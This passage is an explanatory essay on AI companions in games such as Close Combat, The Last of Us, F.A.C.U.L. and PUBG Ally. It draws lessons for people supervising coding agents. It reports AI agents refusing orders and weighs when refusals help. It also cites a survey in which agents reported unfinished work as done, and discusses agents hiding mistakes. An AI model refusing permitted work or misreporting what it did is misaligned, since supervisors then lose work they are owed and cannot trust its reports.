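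The careful companion stops two bad orders for every good one it blocks. Its refusals therefore do more good than harm if carrying out a bad order is more than half as harmful as blocking a good one. That is likely when bad orders get soldiers killed, and less likely when they mainly waste a few minutes.

An explanation can make a mistaken refusal almost harmless. If the player can see that the riflemen are refusing because of a machine gun that another team has just destroyed, overruling them takes seconds. Without an explanation, the player can't tell the 8 mistaken refusals from the 16 justified ones, and has to accept them all or overrule them all. The obedience option in *Close Combat* only lets the player overrule them all. Explanations also carry a risk, because a confident player may overrule refusals that were right.

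In *Close Combat*, the software that decides whether a soldier is afraid to cross the field also controls the machine gun, which makes the soldiers' judgement look better than it might elsewhere. An agent working outside a game has to estimate the danger from incomplete information, so designers should expect some of its refusals to be wrong and make them easy to overrule.

### What a refusal should tell a supervisor

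When an agent refuses an order, it should first acknowledge the order, so that the supervisor doesn't argue about one the agent misread. It should then say that it has decided not to act, so that nobody waits for it to finish something else.

An agent that refuses an order should give a reason the supervisor can check. "Too dangerous" is hard to dispute or act on, but if the agent reports that "a machine gun covers the field from the mill", the commander knows where to look and what to remove. The agent should also report what it is doing in the meantime and what would change its decision.

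Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to delete an old database table, and the agent finds that the table is still in use. It could reply: "I haven't deleted the old orders table, because the billing program read from it 40 minutes ago. I've finished the rest of the clean-up. I'll delete the table if you confirm that billing no longer needs it." The developer can then check whether billing uses the table, and may discover a forgotten program or an error in the agent's reasoning. If the agent had said only that it couldn't complete the request, the developer might have started looking for a missing password.

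That reply describes an agent that openly declines part of a job. An agent that quietly does something other than what the developer asked is a harder problem, because the developer has no refusal to read.

When several agents share a plan, the player needs to learn of a refusal quickly. If one team is supposed to fire on the machine gun while another crosses the field, a refusal by the first puts the second in danger, and the player may notice a colour change in a list too late. The game needs to interrupt the player to report the refusal, or the second team needs an instruction to wait until the firing starts. The go codes in *Full Spectrum Command* could make the second team wait, because a player who has heard that the first team won't fire can withhold the second team's code.

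### Does it help if the agent seems to have feelings?

Simulated fear is useful when the supervisor is practising to lead people. An officer who has only commanded obedient soldiers on a screen may be badly prepared for frightened ones. Two US Marines began adapting *Close Combat* as a training tool in 2002, and Atomic produced an official version, *Close Combat: Marines*, the next year. The Marines' interest shows that they saw this value, but it doesn't show how much trainees learned.

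The case is weaker for software that does ordinary work. GamesBeat's *Why The Last Guardian's AI is a good example for chatbot developers* proposes that assistants such as Alexa should behave more like Trico and sometimes argue back. One of its examples is an assistant that warns against a route to the coffee shop because of congestion. That warning is valuable for its traffic information, which would be just as useful from an assistant with no apparent mood.

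Emotional labels do have the practical advantage of being short. "Panic" sums up gunfire, losses and exhaustion in one word that a busy player can read at a glance. An interface could summarize a robot's weak battery and slipping wheels in a similar way, as long as the supervisor could open the label to see those causes. If the robot only appeared nervous, the supervisor might respond to the emotion and miss the faults.

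Time spent reassuring agents reduces the number one supervisor can direct. In the earlier example, coding agents ran for 12 minutes and then needed 3 minutes of attention, so one supervisor could direct five. If each agent also needed a minute of encouragement per cycle, as a squadmate in *Binary Domain* might, the estimate would fall to 12/4 + 1 = 4.

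## What makes players trust a companion: The Last of Us and experiments on blame

Squadmates in *Binary Domain* keep track of how far they trust the player. Naughty Dog, the studio that made the 2013 game *The Last of Us*, worried about what the player would think of the companion. The player controls Joel, who crosses a ruined United States with Ellie, a 14-year-old girl. They sneak past or fight human bandits, called hunters, and people whom a fungus has turned into violent monsters. The squad AI controls Ellie, and the story fails if the player can't stand her. In the conference talk *Ellie*, Max Dyckhoff explained how Naughty Dog tried to make Ellie's behavior in fights match her character in the story.

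"Trust" can refer to whether players like a companion and want it around, whether they rely on it to do part of the job, or whom they blame when something goes wrong. Calibrated trust, which depends on how often the companion gets things right, is different from all three.

### Where Ellie stands

In early versions of the game, Ellie wandered off and picked fights. Enemies kept grabbing her and the player had to stop everything to save her, according to Kill Screen's *How Ellie's pathfinding made you love her*, a report on Dyckhoff's talk. This was annoying and made her look helpless, which the writers didn't want. According to AI and Games' *Endure and Survive* (2020), her final behaviour came together only in the last five months before release. The new Ellie stayed close to Joel.

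Panwar (2022), in *The NPC AI of The Last of Us*, describes how the game finds her a place to walk:

1. It draws straight lines from Joel to a region around him. Each line that gets there without hitting anything gives a possible position for Ellie.
2. From each position, it draws a line forward, to rule out places where she would soon walk into a wall.
3. It draws a line from Joel to each of those forward points, to check that nothing would come between them.

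Suppose Joel is walking along a path, and a fence begins a few steps ahead on his right. The ground to his right and the ground in front of it are clear, so that position passes the first two tests. But the forward point is on the far side of the fence, so the third test rejects the position and Ellie walks on his left. Without that test, she could end up behind fences and doors. The game then rates the positions that are left.

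Naughty Dog reused the system in *Uncharted 4*, an adventure game in which companions also climb. Chou recalls in *Behind the Scenes* that companions flickered between walking and climbing whenever the player switched quickly between the two. Naughty Dog fixed this by making companions wait until the player had switched and moved some distance. A coding agent could have the same fault if it changed its plan after every remark from the developer.

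When Joel sneaks, Ellie needs somewhere to hide. The game already had a list of hiding places for enemy soldiers, but it had too few for her, so the game also searches for surfaces around Joel. It compares the places by whether enemies can see each one now, whether they are likely to see it soon, and how near it is to Joel.

The programmers first planned to have Ellie step aside whenever the player walked towards her. That looked unnatural, and test players rarely tried to walk through her anyway. In the finished game she stays where she is until the last moment, then moves and scolds Joel.

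Staying close to Joel reduces Ellie's mistakes, because she is less likely to run into an enemy by herself. It also makes her remaining mistakes harder to recognise. Panwar points out that if something goes wrong while she is at Joel's side, the player can blame it on having been too exposed.

### When she helps

Bruce Straley and Neil Druckmann, who directed the game, planned for Ellie not to shoot a human until the end, when she would save Joel. In an interview quoted in PlayStation LifeStyle's *Naughty Dog Talks Yet Another Alternate The Last of Us Ending*, they said this felt dishonest for someone living in such a world. The plan was also turning the game into an escort mission, in which the player mainly protects a defenceless character. They rewrote the story so that Ellie was capable from the start.

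In the finished game, Ellie sometimes throws a bottle at a monster lunging at Joel, and she can stab enemies in the back. She very occasionally hands over a health pack. Dyckhoff wanted players to see her as a helpful companion, "not an ammo dispenser". If she supplied everything the player needed, the player might value her only for the supplies.

Once Ellie had a gun, she was too good with it and made the fights easy. According to Kill Screen, the team lowered her rate of fire, added an animation in which she looks indecisive, and made her shoot at nonexistent enemies when she was off-screen. The player presumably hears her joining in while the real enemies stay standing. These changes preserve the player's share of the fighting, which matters in a game but isn't something people would normally want from an agent at work.

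Ellie is likeable partly for reasons unrelated to her usefulness. She speaks certain lines only when Joel is within a metre of her, so they feel like remarks between two people. Panwar cites an online survey by other researchers in which players rated what they look for in a companion from 0 to 4. Personality came first at 3.82 and importance to the story second at 3.70, and neither requires a companion to be good in a fight. Sensitivity to the situation came third at 3.53.

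Naughty Dog also exaggerated its companions' gunfire. Anthony Newman, co-director of the sequel, told GameSpot that allies in almost all of the studio's earlier games did "fake damage", meaning their bullets clearly hurt enemies less than the player's did. In *The Last of Us Part II Companion and Enemy AI*, Palumbo quotes Newman's promise that allies' bullets in the sequel would do exactly as much damage as the player's whenever the player saw them hit.

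The change matters because players can plan around an ally only if the ally's actions have the effect they appear to have. Suppose an enemy falls after four of the player's bullets, and the player sees an ally hit that enemy three times. If the ally's bullets do the same damage as the player's, one more will be enough, and the player can reasonably step out of cover to fire it. If they do a quarter of the damage, the three hits add up to less than one of the player's, and the enemy will survive three more. Newman was promoting an unreleased game, but the reasoning is sound.

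### Why enemies overlook her

Ellie sometimes runs out in front of a guard, however well she chooses her hiding places. Naughty Dog first let the guards react to her as they would to Joel. Players found this frustrating, so the studio made enemies ignore her when Joel is hidden, which Kill Screen calls a difficult late compromise on realism.

According to AI and Games, a hunter in The Last of Us usually has to keep Joel in view for a second or two before noticing him, or less during a fight. But if Joel is crouching behind a shop counter while Ellie stands in the open doorway, the hunter will carry on with his patrol even if she is in view for longer.

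The designers' main reason, as Dyckhoff put it, was that "you can never hate Ellie". The player can't steer her, so if she set off an alarm, the player would be punished for something they couldn't have prevented and might lose several minutes of careful sneaking. Few players would forgive this often, however well written she was.

Straley and Druckmann had considered letting enemies notice some of Ellie's mistakes. An enemy would have had a small chance of noticing her when she bumped into him or walked right in front of him, and she would have apologised to Joel after the fight. The team recorded the dialogue but ran out of time to make it work. The apology would have been useful because players would have known from it that the alarm wasn't their fault, whereas keeping Ellie close encourages them to blame themselves.

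The 2017 shooter *Ghost Recon Wildlands* does the same thing. It gives the player three squadmates, and software called the Overlord steers them away from places where enemies might see them. Game Developer's *Why Friendly AI Cheat in Ghost Recon Wildlands* describes a squadmate warning about a helicopter overhead. The player has to lie down until it passes, but the squadmates don't, because enemies can't see them while the player is sneaking and undetected.

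Mark Botta, who programmed the infected in *The Last of Us*, wrote that the aim was to make characters "not stupid before making them smart". A game can do this either by stopping a character from doing something stupid or by making sure it doesn't matter when they do. Ellie's design uses both methods, and the player can't always tell them apart.

| Choice | What it does to her ability | What it does to her mistakes |
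| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing paths before she walks | Improves it | Prevents some |
| Rating hiding places by who can see them | Improves it | Prevents some |
| Letting her stab enemies and throw bottles | Improves it | None |
| Keeping her close to Joel | Improves it slightly | Prevents some and blurs who caused the rest |
| Making enemies ignore her | None | Removes their consequences |
| Lowering her rate of fire | Reduces it on purpose | None |
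| Shots at enemies who don't exist | None | None, but she seems busier than she is |

The disguise is imperfect. PlayStation LifeStyle remarked that Ellie runs into enemies' line of sight "a lot". A player who notices this learns that she is clumsy but that her clumsiness is harmless, and can safely stop worrying about her. The player is then right to rely on her even though she isn't good at hiding, and would be wrong to do so only in a place where guards could detect her.

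Newman also described how an ally who stays far back, out of sight, never causes trouble but leaves the player feeling alone. Dyckhoff's team had the same worry about Ellie. Keeping her out of the way would easily have avoided any risk, but it would also have removed the reason for having her.

### Whom players blame

Designers can make a companion's mistakes look like the player's, but players also bring their own assumptions about who is at fault. Kevin McGee and colleagues at the National University of Singapore studied these assumptions in a series of experiments. They used simple cooperative games and varied whether players thought their team-mate was a person or a program.

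In *Are artificial team mates scapegoats in computer games* (2011), Merritt, Tan and colleagues had 16 people play versions of a team game with either a human or a program as a team-mate. Players were told, truly or falsely, which one they had. This separated the effect of the team-mate's behavior from the effect of the player's belief about it. What players believed about their team-mate changed how they assigned credit and blame, and made their assessments of its skill inaccurate.

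A label is enough to change whom players blame, so blame is poor evidence of who made the mistake. But the study was small and qualitative, and its main findings do not show that players always blame the machine. The result about skill is more worrying for people who supervise agents, because they will give an agent the wrong jobs if they misjudge its skill.

People also misjudge their own behaviour towards a team-mate. In *Protecting artificial team-mates*, Merritt and McGee had 32 people play two sessions of a cooperative game, one with a program and one with a partner they presumed to be human. A player could yell at the enemy to draw its fire away from the partner. Afterwards, players overwhelmingly said they had done this more for the presumed human, but the game's logs showed they had done it more for the program.

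A designer who had only interviewed the players would have concluded that they neglected the program. The logs don't support that conclusion, but they can't show why players protected the program. Players may have cared about it, or they may have thought it less able to look after itself, in which case the extra protection would be a sign of low trust.

*Choosing human team mates* (Merritt, McGee and colleagues, 2011) treats a partner's perceived identity as shaping both how much players enjoy a game and whom they would rather play with. So a designer can't assume that a low rating for an AI partner reflects how it played, unless players also rated the same behaviour when it was presented as a human's.

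### Can a designer close the gap?

*Closing the Gap* (Ong, 2014), a thesis supervised by McGee, tested whether changes to a game could make people treat the two kinds of team-mate more alike. Each of its two experiments had at least 60 players and compared two versions of a game and both kinds of team-mate. Ong recorded what players chose and how emotionally difficult they found the choice.

In *Defend the Pass*, monsters come through a mountain pass and the player chooses whether to sacrifice the team-mate. Ong changed how the game displayed scores. In *Return the Ball*, the player chooses between a front paddle and a back one. In one version, the choice decides whether the player or the team-mate gets to play. In the other, both paddles contribute to the result, so the player is only choosing a role.

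| | Difference in choices | Difference in emotional difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing the score display | Changed | Did not change |
| Making the partners depend on each other | Changed | Changed |

Ong's explanation is that one of the two still had to sacrifice something under the new score display, and players still found this harder with one kind of partner than with the other. When both paddles counted, neither had to lose out, so players had no such choice to feel bad about.

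The first result suggests that a dashboard that displays each agent's score may change how often a supervisor assigns it work without changing how the supervisor feels about it. Someone who looks only at the assignments would think that the supervisor's opinion had changed too.

### A partner people don't want

In Ong's games, the partner's identity mattered. A 2021 study of the card game Hanabi compared two programs as partners and found that people can strongly prefer one without scoring any better with it.

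In Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outwards, so each can see everyone's cards except their own. The team tries to lay down cards of each colour in order from one to five. Players may give only a limited number of hints, such as which of a partner's cards are red. A good hint therefore has to convey more than its literal meaning, and the partner has to work out why the player chose that hint over another.

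In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu and colleagues had 29 people play with two AI partners without telling them which was which. SmartBot follows rules written by a programmer. Other-Play learned the game through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves with practice, using a method meant to help it play with partners it hadn't trained with.

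The scores showed no statistically significant difference, but the opinions did. People preferred SmartBot on nearly every subjective measure, including teamwork, trust and how easy the partner was to understand, and generally viewed the learned partner negatively.

With only 29 people, the study could have missed a modest difference in scores, but a difference that small would hardly explain such a lopsided preference. A likelier reason is that a person giving a hint has to guess what the partner will do with it. If the partner plays a sensible but baffling card, the person can't tell whether the hint worked, which makes the next hint harder to choose. In *The Last of Us Part II*, the developers tried to make allies' bullets predictable for much the same reason.

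Another experiment compared all-human teams, mixed teams of people and AI, and AI-only teams. It found an even wider gap between how people felt about their teams and how the teams performed. AI-only teams did best, followed by mixed teams, then all-human ones. Yet people in mixed teams rated their team's shared understanding 58% lower than people in all-human teams did, and these ratings didn't predict performance.

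The human's effort can also distort these comparisons. *Willingness to work as a predictor of human-agent team success* (2025) links a team's results to the person's willingness to work, so a keen group of testers could make a mediocre partner look good. Having each person play with both partners, as Siu and colleagues did, reduces that risk.

The Singapore experiments and the Hanabi study came before today's coding agents, so their results may not fully apply to them. People might like a partner that can explain a puzzling move more than they liked Other-Play, but its explanations might also persuade them to trust a bad move. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers who use current agents, those who knew of a security or privacy problem were more likely to approve actions without checking them closely. This may be because heavy users hear of more problems and face more approval requests,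 but the result doesn't suggest that bad news makes people rely on agents less.

### Four questions instead of one

A single question such as "Do you trust your team-mate?" would mix up all of these results. Each of the following measures would isolate one attitude.

| Attitude | How to measure it | What can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liking | Ask which partner people would choose again | The partner's label, or how easy it is to follow |
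| Reliance | Log what people leave to the partner without checking | People's own accounts of what they did |
| Blame | Ask who caused a failure, then compare with the log | The partner's label, or how close it was to the player |
| Calibrated trust | Ask people to predict the partner's next ten results, then count | Errors that people never see |

In the Hanabi study, liking changed while the score stayed about the same. The protection study found that players' accounts of their behaviour contradicted the logs. In the scapegoat study, a label changed whom players blamed. Players can like Ellie and safely rely on her while having a poor idea of how well she hides.

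These attitudes affect one another. A supervisor who dislikes an agent may give it less to do and so learn less about what it can handle. Blaming the wrong agent has a similar effect, because the supervisor then watches that agent instead of the faulty one.

Only the last measure in the table shows how much checking a supervisor should do. Suppose a developer expects an agent to get nine of its next ten jobs right, but it gets six. The developer may be happy with the agent but would still be wrong to leave its work unchecked.

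### What a hidden error does to a supervisor

When Ellie runs in front of a guard, the game hides her error and prevents its consequences. The guard doesn't raise the alarm, so the player has nothing to fix. A coding agent that hides a mistake leaves the broken code in place, and somebody has to find it later, usually when it is harder to trace.

Suppose an agent does 100 jobs and gets 10 wrong. Checking a job takes 5 minutes and always finds the fault, while a missed fault takes 100 minutes to repair later. Checking every job takes 500 minutes, and checking none leads to 1,000 minutes of repairs, so checking is worthwhile.

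Now suppose the agent's reports are so polished that the supervisor learns of only two of the ten faults. The agent appears to fail 2% of the time, so the supervisor expects to lose only 200 minutes by checking nothing. The supervisor reasonably stops checking and loses 1,000 minutes instead of 500. The agent's work hasn't changed, but the hidden faults lead the supervisor to the wrong decision.

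It also makes the cause harder to find. If an agent's bad edit makes another agent's test fail, the supervisor may suspect the second agent or the original instructions. Panwar's point about Ellie applies here, because a supervisor who worked closely with the agents may blame themselves.

The example is plausible, since many of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed often had agents report unfinished work as done. The agents may not intend to hide anything, but the effect on the supervisor is the same.

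*Uncharted 4* treats the player's own mistakes differently. When an enemy finds a body, the game highlights it so the player can learn what gave them away. Markers also turn from white to yellow to orange as an enemy grows suspicious, which gives the player time to react before the enemy is fully alert. These cues provide an early warning and a visible cause, the two things a supervisor needs from an agent.

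Ellie's unused apology could be a model for an agent's report on a failed job, though "sorry" is the least useful part. The agent might write: "The login tests are failing because I renamed a field that the payment page still uses. You didn't ask for the new name. I've changed it back and am running both sets of tests again." The developer learns who caused the problem, where to look and what is happening now.

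But an agent needn't interrupt the supervisor over every slip. If it mistypes a name, sees a test fail and corrects the name a second later, an alert would waste the supervisor's attention. The correction can go in a log that the supervisor reads at the end of the day. The log should also count corrections, because an agent that corrects itself twice in one job and 30 times in the next has probably reached work it can't do reliably.

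## How spoken orders are misread: Tencent's F.A.C.U.L.

Game companions that take spoken orders can misunderstand them, unlike Ellie in *The Last of Us*, who takes no orders from the player. In 2024, Tencent's MoreFun Studios demonstrated F.A.C.U.L., short for "FPS AI Companion who Understands Language" (an FPS is a first-person shooter). The studio has tested it in *Arena Breakout: Infinite*, a shooter in which players search for loot and try to get out alive. A player can tell a squadmate to "take cover behind that tree", and the squadmate usually does.

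Voice control in shooters is much older than F.A.C.U.L. In *See Arena Breakout*, Byrne (2024) remembers giving spoken orders in the PlayStation 2 game *SOCOM*, which accepted very few commands and sometimes failed to recognise them. In F.A.C.U.L., players choose their own words, and the software has to interpret them.

### The path of one order

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *F.A.C.U.L*, describe how the system handles an order. For "take cover behind that tree", the steps are roughly these:

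1. Speech recognition turns the player's words into text.
2. A small language model called BERT-FID splits the text into an action (move to cover) and a target (that tree), and gives its reading a confidence score.
3. If the score is below a set threshold, a larger language model interprets the order instead.
4. A search works out which object in the game the player means.
5. The squadmate's behaviour tree carries out the move, and a synthetic voice replies with something like "Copy that".

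A mistake at any of the first four steps can send the squadmate to the wrong place, and the player can't tell from the result which step failed.

BERT-FID sorts orders into 25 categories and splits sentences that contain more than one part. "Hold position at the red door, I will grab the loot" is an order followed by a statement of what the player will do. A model that failed to split the sentence might send the squadmate to get the loot.

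The larger model has about 14 times as many parameters. It receives the recent conversation and a list of the actions a squadmate can perform, and writes a short program that combines them. Wei and colleagues give the example "I'll open the door, Echo 2, frag the room", where "frag" means to throw in a grenade. The program for this order checks that the door has opened, because a grenade thrown at a closed door would bounce back at the squad. The larger model can also use earlier orders to interpret "Go to the place I just asked you to go".

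### Teaching a small model to be unsure

A model trained only on orders that fit its categories may put an unfamiliar order into one of them with high confidence. The squadmate will then do the wrong thing without hesitation.

Wei and colleagues therefore trained BERT-FID on both supported and unsupported orders. When an order is supported, the training raises the probability the model gives to the correct category. Unsupported orders have no correct category, so the training teaches the model to spread its probability evenly across all the categories.

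Suppose the model had only four categories: move, attack, throw and follow. After training, it might give "retreat to the river" a 97% probability of being a move. "Everyone else, do the same" should get about 25% in each category, because its meaning depends on the previous order. No category would come near the threshold, so the order would go to the larger model.

In a test on 2,550 orders, an ordinary version of the small model handed 229 to the larger one, while BERT-FID handed over 402. The pair's accuracy rose from 83.1% to 88.6%. BERT-FID was also slightly more accurate by itself (74.9% against 71.4%), so better handovers explain only part of the gain.

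By the same figures, the confidence check misses many of BERT-FID's mistakes. Working alone, BERT-FID misread about 640 of the 2,550 orders. Even if it would have misread all 402 of the orders it handed over, about 240 other misread orders got past the check. The two models together misread about 290 orders, so at least four in five of those were orders that BERT-FID had wrongly scored as clear.

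### Which tree?

Grounding is easier in a game than in most other settings because the developers can label everything. F.A.C.U.L. can distinguish more than 17,000 objects, according to Tencent's *Gamers Have a New Teammate* (2025). For each object, the game stores labels such as "broken", "blue" and "car", along with its position, direction, size and nearby cover.

The search first compares the player's words with the labels. If it finds too few good matches, it compares the words with pictures of the objects. It then ranks the candidates by how well they fit the player's position and the direction the player is facing. Wei and colleagues illustrate the ranking with five objects, where higher scores are better:

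| Object | Match with the words | Distance | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |

The system picks object 1. Object 3 matches the description best but is too far away, and object 5 is close but in the wrong direction. If these were trees, a search by words alone would send the squadmate to a distant tree because it matched the description slightly better.

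The software also has to interpret "behind" by choosing one of several positions around the tree, and the safe one depends on where the enemies are. If they are on the far side of the tree, a squadmate who goes behind it from the player's point of view will be exposed to their fire.

Some orders need several searches. If a player sends a squadmate to look for a cardboard box behind a red sofa on the motel's first floor, the system finds the floor, then the sofa, then a box near the sofa. If it picks the wrong sofa, it will look for the box in the wrong place.

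Wei and colleagues also measured how often the right objects made it onto the list of candidates. The ranking can only choose objects from this list. The search found 89% of the right objects with five places on the list and 95% with 20. A general-purpose image model found only 40% with five places, but training it on the game's own objects raised this to 76%.

Orders to F.A.C.U.L. fail for different reasons. The system can't find "the second window from the left on the second floor" because its search handles spatial arrangements badly. "Go to the richest building" may fail because no label records what players mean by "richest", which the developers could fix by adding one. If a player asks a squadmate to count down, the larger model may interpret the request correctly, but the behaviour tree has no countdown, so the squadmate can only refuse.

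### One order in eight

To test the whole system, Wei and colleagues collected those 2,550 orders from 100 sessions of play. Players gave a thumbs-up when a squadmate did what they wanted and a thumbs-down when it didn't. At least two experienced players reviewed each failure and recorded what the squadmate should have done. The researchers then compared F.A.C.U.L. with a simpler version and with one that used the larger model for every order:

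| Version | Accuracy | Average response time | Orders handled per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model, search by labels | 73.9% | 599 ms | 2,050 |
| F.A.C.U.L. | 87.2% | 613 ms | 916 |
| Larger model for every order, search by pictures | 89.2% | 614 ms | 210 |

The version with the larger model would make each player wait only one millisecond longer, but the same servers could handle fewer orders. Tencent gave up two percentage points of accuracy to serve more than four times as many orders. That makes sense for a company paying for the servers, but it doesn't help the player.

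F.A.C.U.L. is 87.2% accurate, so it gets about one order in eight wrong. Test sessions averaged about 25 orders, so a player would see about three mistakes per session.

Plans that need several orders are more likely to fail. If errors are independent, all the orders in a five-order plan succeed only about half the time (0.872⁵ ≈ 0.504). To raise that to nine times in ten, the system would need to get about 98% of single orders right.

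Errors probably aren't independent. A player who says "follow me" five times may have no trouble, while one who uses an unfamiliar nickname for a building may fail every time. If mistakes cluster like this, more than half of five-order plans will succeed, but some players' plans will fail much more often than average.

The accuracy figure covers only interpreting the text and finding the object, so counting speech recognition errors would lower it. A thumbs-up also depends on what the player noticed. Someone in a firefight might approve without noticing that a squadmate took cover behind the wrong tree.

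### Twenty-four players who knew the system

Wei and colleagues then asked 24 regular players to compare F.A.C.U.L. with playing with randomly matched human teammates, controlling squadmates through a command wheel, and playing alone. A command wheel is an on-screen ring of preset orders, such as "attack" and "retreat", that the player chooses from.

Players most enjoyed playing with F.A.C.U.L. and human teammates, and thought both helped them win. They preferred F.A.C.U.L. for interaction, accurate execution of orders, efficient collaboration and casual play. The command wheel came last on most questions.

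The researchers chose participants who played often and had already used F.A.C.U.L., so that they would know all four modes. This makes the result hard to generalise, because people who disliked talking to squadmates had less reason to keep using the system, and newcomers wouldn't yet know which phrases work. The researchers asked players what they preferred and didn't count wins or failed orders, so the study can't show that F.A.C.U.L. made squads more effective.

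Human teammates also had a disadvantage, because strangers in this game often want different things. One may want to fight while another wants to sneak past everyone and leave. An AI squadmate that follows orders avoids this conflict, but so would a friend. Tencent leaves open whether players will prefer AI companions to people.

### Teammates: where the player is looking

In November 2025, Ubisoft (2025) announced Teammates, a prototype shooter in which the player leads two robots, Sofia and Pablo, through an enemy base. A voice assistant called Jaspar answers questions and changes settings. The player starts without a gun and has to tell the robots where to hide, whom to shoot and when.

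Teammates uses the player's gaze as well as their words to work out which object an order refers to. Engadget's *Ubisoft made a prototype game with voice-controlled AI teammates* describes footage from Ubisoft in which the player tells Sofia to "stand behind a barrel" and she takes into account where the player is looking. In a yard with six identical barrels, labels can't identify the right one, but the player is probably facing it. Gaze is less useful if the player looks away before finishing the sentence, as someone under fire may well do. Recording where the player was looking when they said "barrel", rather than when they finished the order, would help.

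The robots can't see the barrel as the player does. GamesBeat's *Ubisoft’s ‘Teammates’ demo showcases the future of AI NPCs* (2025) explains that the language model receives written descriptions of objects, while behaviour trees handle actions such as shooting and taking cover. The assistant, Jaspar, couldn't read graffiti on a wall. When GamesBeat asked how to heal, Jaspar gave directions to health packs, although the demo had no health packs or healing. That is worse than F.A.C.U.L.'s refusal to count down, because the player may waste time looking for the health packs.

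Some of the robots' replies show how they understood an order. Scullion (2025), in *First-person report*, describes telling the robot Pablo to get ready to shoot a guard on command. Pablo answered that he was "waiting for your order", which confirmed that he wouldn't fire yet, whereas "Copy that" would not have shown whether he understood that he should wait.

In a later fight, Scullion told Sofia to go right and distract the guards so that Pablo could flank them, also on the right. Scullion may have meant to send both robots the same way, but it sounds like a slip, and neither robot asked about it. Sofia agreed to cause a ruckus but didn't repeat the direction, so the reply couldn't expose any mistake.

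Delays are another problem. Ubisoft's early characters took more than three seconds to respond to speech, according to Computer Weekly's *In video games of the future, your AI teammates will actually listen* (2026). Engineers cut this to 1.5 seconds, partly by letting a robot start moving as soon as the language model produces its first instruction. The early start gives the player less chance to catch a misreading before the robot acts on it.

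Ubisoft gave the prototype to "a few hundred players" in a closed playtest. This shows that people outside the development team could play it, and GamesBeat reports that their feedback led to at least one new feature. But Ubisoft's announcement gives no error rate and no comparison with buttons, so the playtest doesn't show how often the robots misread orders or whether players would choose speech over buttons. Press reports don't show this either, because they describe short demonstrations to which Ubisoft invited reporters. Ubisoft also paid for the GamesBeat reporter's travel.

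On 19 November 2026, Ubisoft announced that it had turned the team into a subsidiary called Motherbrain. Gamereactor's *Ubisoft founds Motherbrain, a studio dedicated to generative AI in games* (2026) says that Motherbrain will develop technology for Ubisoft and other companies, but that there is no date for the technology's use in a released game. Other developers are trying similar ideas. For example, NVIDIA describes PUBG Ally as a teammate that takes both voice and text orders.

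### Speech compared with buttons

Wei and colleagues rightly object that an order such as "attack" on a command wheel doesn't specify a target. But buttons can be used to give targeted orders. In *Republic Commando*, the player points at a target and presses one key. The clearer advantage of speech is that one sentence can combine several actions, add a condition such as "when I say so", or refer to something the player can't see.

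Buttons are faster than speech for simple orders. "Take cover behind that tree" takes about two seconds to say, and the squadmate then takes at least another half second to respond, while a key press takes a fraction of that time. Speech makes up some of the difference on longer orders, such as "Move to the green car, and then come back", which would take two selections on a wheel with a wait in between.

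Speech also leaves the player's hands and eyes free. *LeagueBot* (2026), which describes a voice companion for beginners in the competitive game *League of Legends*, notes that voice can help players without making them switch screens. It adds that researchers have hardly studied voice-based language models in fast competitive games, so the benefit is plausible but not well tested.

A command wheel lists everything a squadmate can do, but a voice interface doesn't, so players discover the limits of F.A.C.U.L. when their requests fail. After a few failures, a player may stick to phrases that have worked, and speech then offers little more than the wheel did. The missing list matters less when there are few actions to remember. In the virtual reality puzzle game in *What Can I Do for You* (2026), players can order a companion to walk somewhere or push one of five coloured stones.

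Buttons also make mistakes easier to see, at least when the game previews the order, as *Republic Commando* does with holograms. A player who gives a spoken order may not find out it was misread until a squadmate runs the wrong way.

Pointing and speech can work together. A player could point at a tree and say "take cover there". Pointing would identify the tree, so the software would only have to interpret the action.

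### When to act, ask or show

Whether the squad should ask the player to clarify an order or act on its best guess depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. Asking about every order would be too tedious for the player, but acting on every guess would sometimes get the squad killed.

Suppose a question takes three seconds and always clears up the misunderstanding. Asking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above a threshold, which is 60% (3/5) if running to the wrong tree wastes five seconds and 5% (3/60) if a grenade in the wrong room is as bad as losing a minute. F.A.C.U.L.'s overall error rate is about 13%, so a squadmate should usually ask before throwing a grenade but run to the tree without asking.

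This rule depends on a good estimate of the chance of a mistake, which a confidence score may not provide. In the test, BERT-FID misread at least 11% of the orders it scored as clear enough to handle alone. A squadmate that asked only when the score was low would not have asked about these orders.

Showing the player how the game interpreted an order helps even when the score is wrong. The game could outline the chosen tree while the squadmate says "Moving to the dead tree by the road". The squadmate can set off immediately, because the player has time to say "No, the other one" while he is running. A thrown grenade can't be taken back, so the game should outline the target room and wait a moment before the squadmate throws. Jaspar can already make an object glow yellow when a player asks, so the outline needn't be hard to build.

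When a question is necessary, it should offer choices. Scullion told Jaspar that he was colour blind and asked for a suitable display. Jaspar listed four kinds of colour blindness, so Scullion could answer "the third one". A player can likewise give a short answer to "The tree by the wall or the one by the road?", whereas "Please repeat the order" makes the player say the same ambiguous sentence again.

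Larger orders justify a longer exchange. *Adaptive Command* (2025) describes a voice system for *StarCraft II* in which a language model recommends a strategy at the start of a match, and the player can accept it or ask for alternatives. The player has time for a short discussion because nobody is attacking yet, and it is worth having because a bad strategy could lose the match.

A coding agent could follow similar rules. If a developer tells it to "look at the old login tests", it can open the files it thinks the developer means and name them in its reply. If the developer tells it to delete those tests, it should list the files before deleting them. If it can easily restore the files, it could instead delete them immediately and show the list with an undo button.

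## Talking and acting at the same time: PUBG Ally

F.A.C.U.L.'s squadmates speak mainly to answer the player. In June 2026, the South Korean company Krafton let the public try a companion in *PUBG: Battlegrounds* that also starts conversations and has to keep fighting while it talks. In this shooter, players land unarmed on an island, search buildings for weapons and fight until one player or team is left.

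Krafton calls the software PUBG Ally and the character Ella. For two weeks, players could team up with Ella against other human-AI pairs, according to TechRadar. Krafton had announced in 2025 that the AI teammate could bring items the player asked for, help revive teammates and make its own decisions in a fight.

### A fast layer and a slow one

A player can die in less than the second or two it takes to speak a sentence, so Krafton split the work between a behaviour tree and a small language model. The behaviour tree handles movement, aiming and reactions to gunfire in real time. The language model interprets what the player says, coordinates with the player and writes Ella's lines. It runs when the player speaks or when something happens in the match, so Ella can also speak first.

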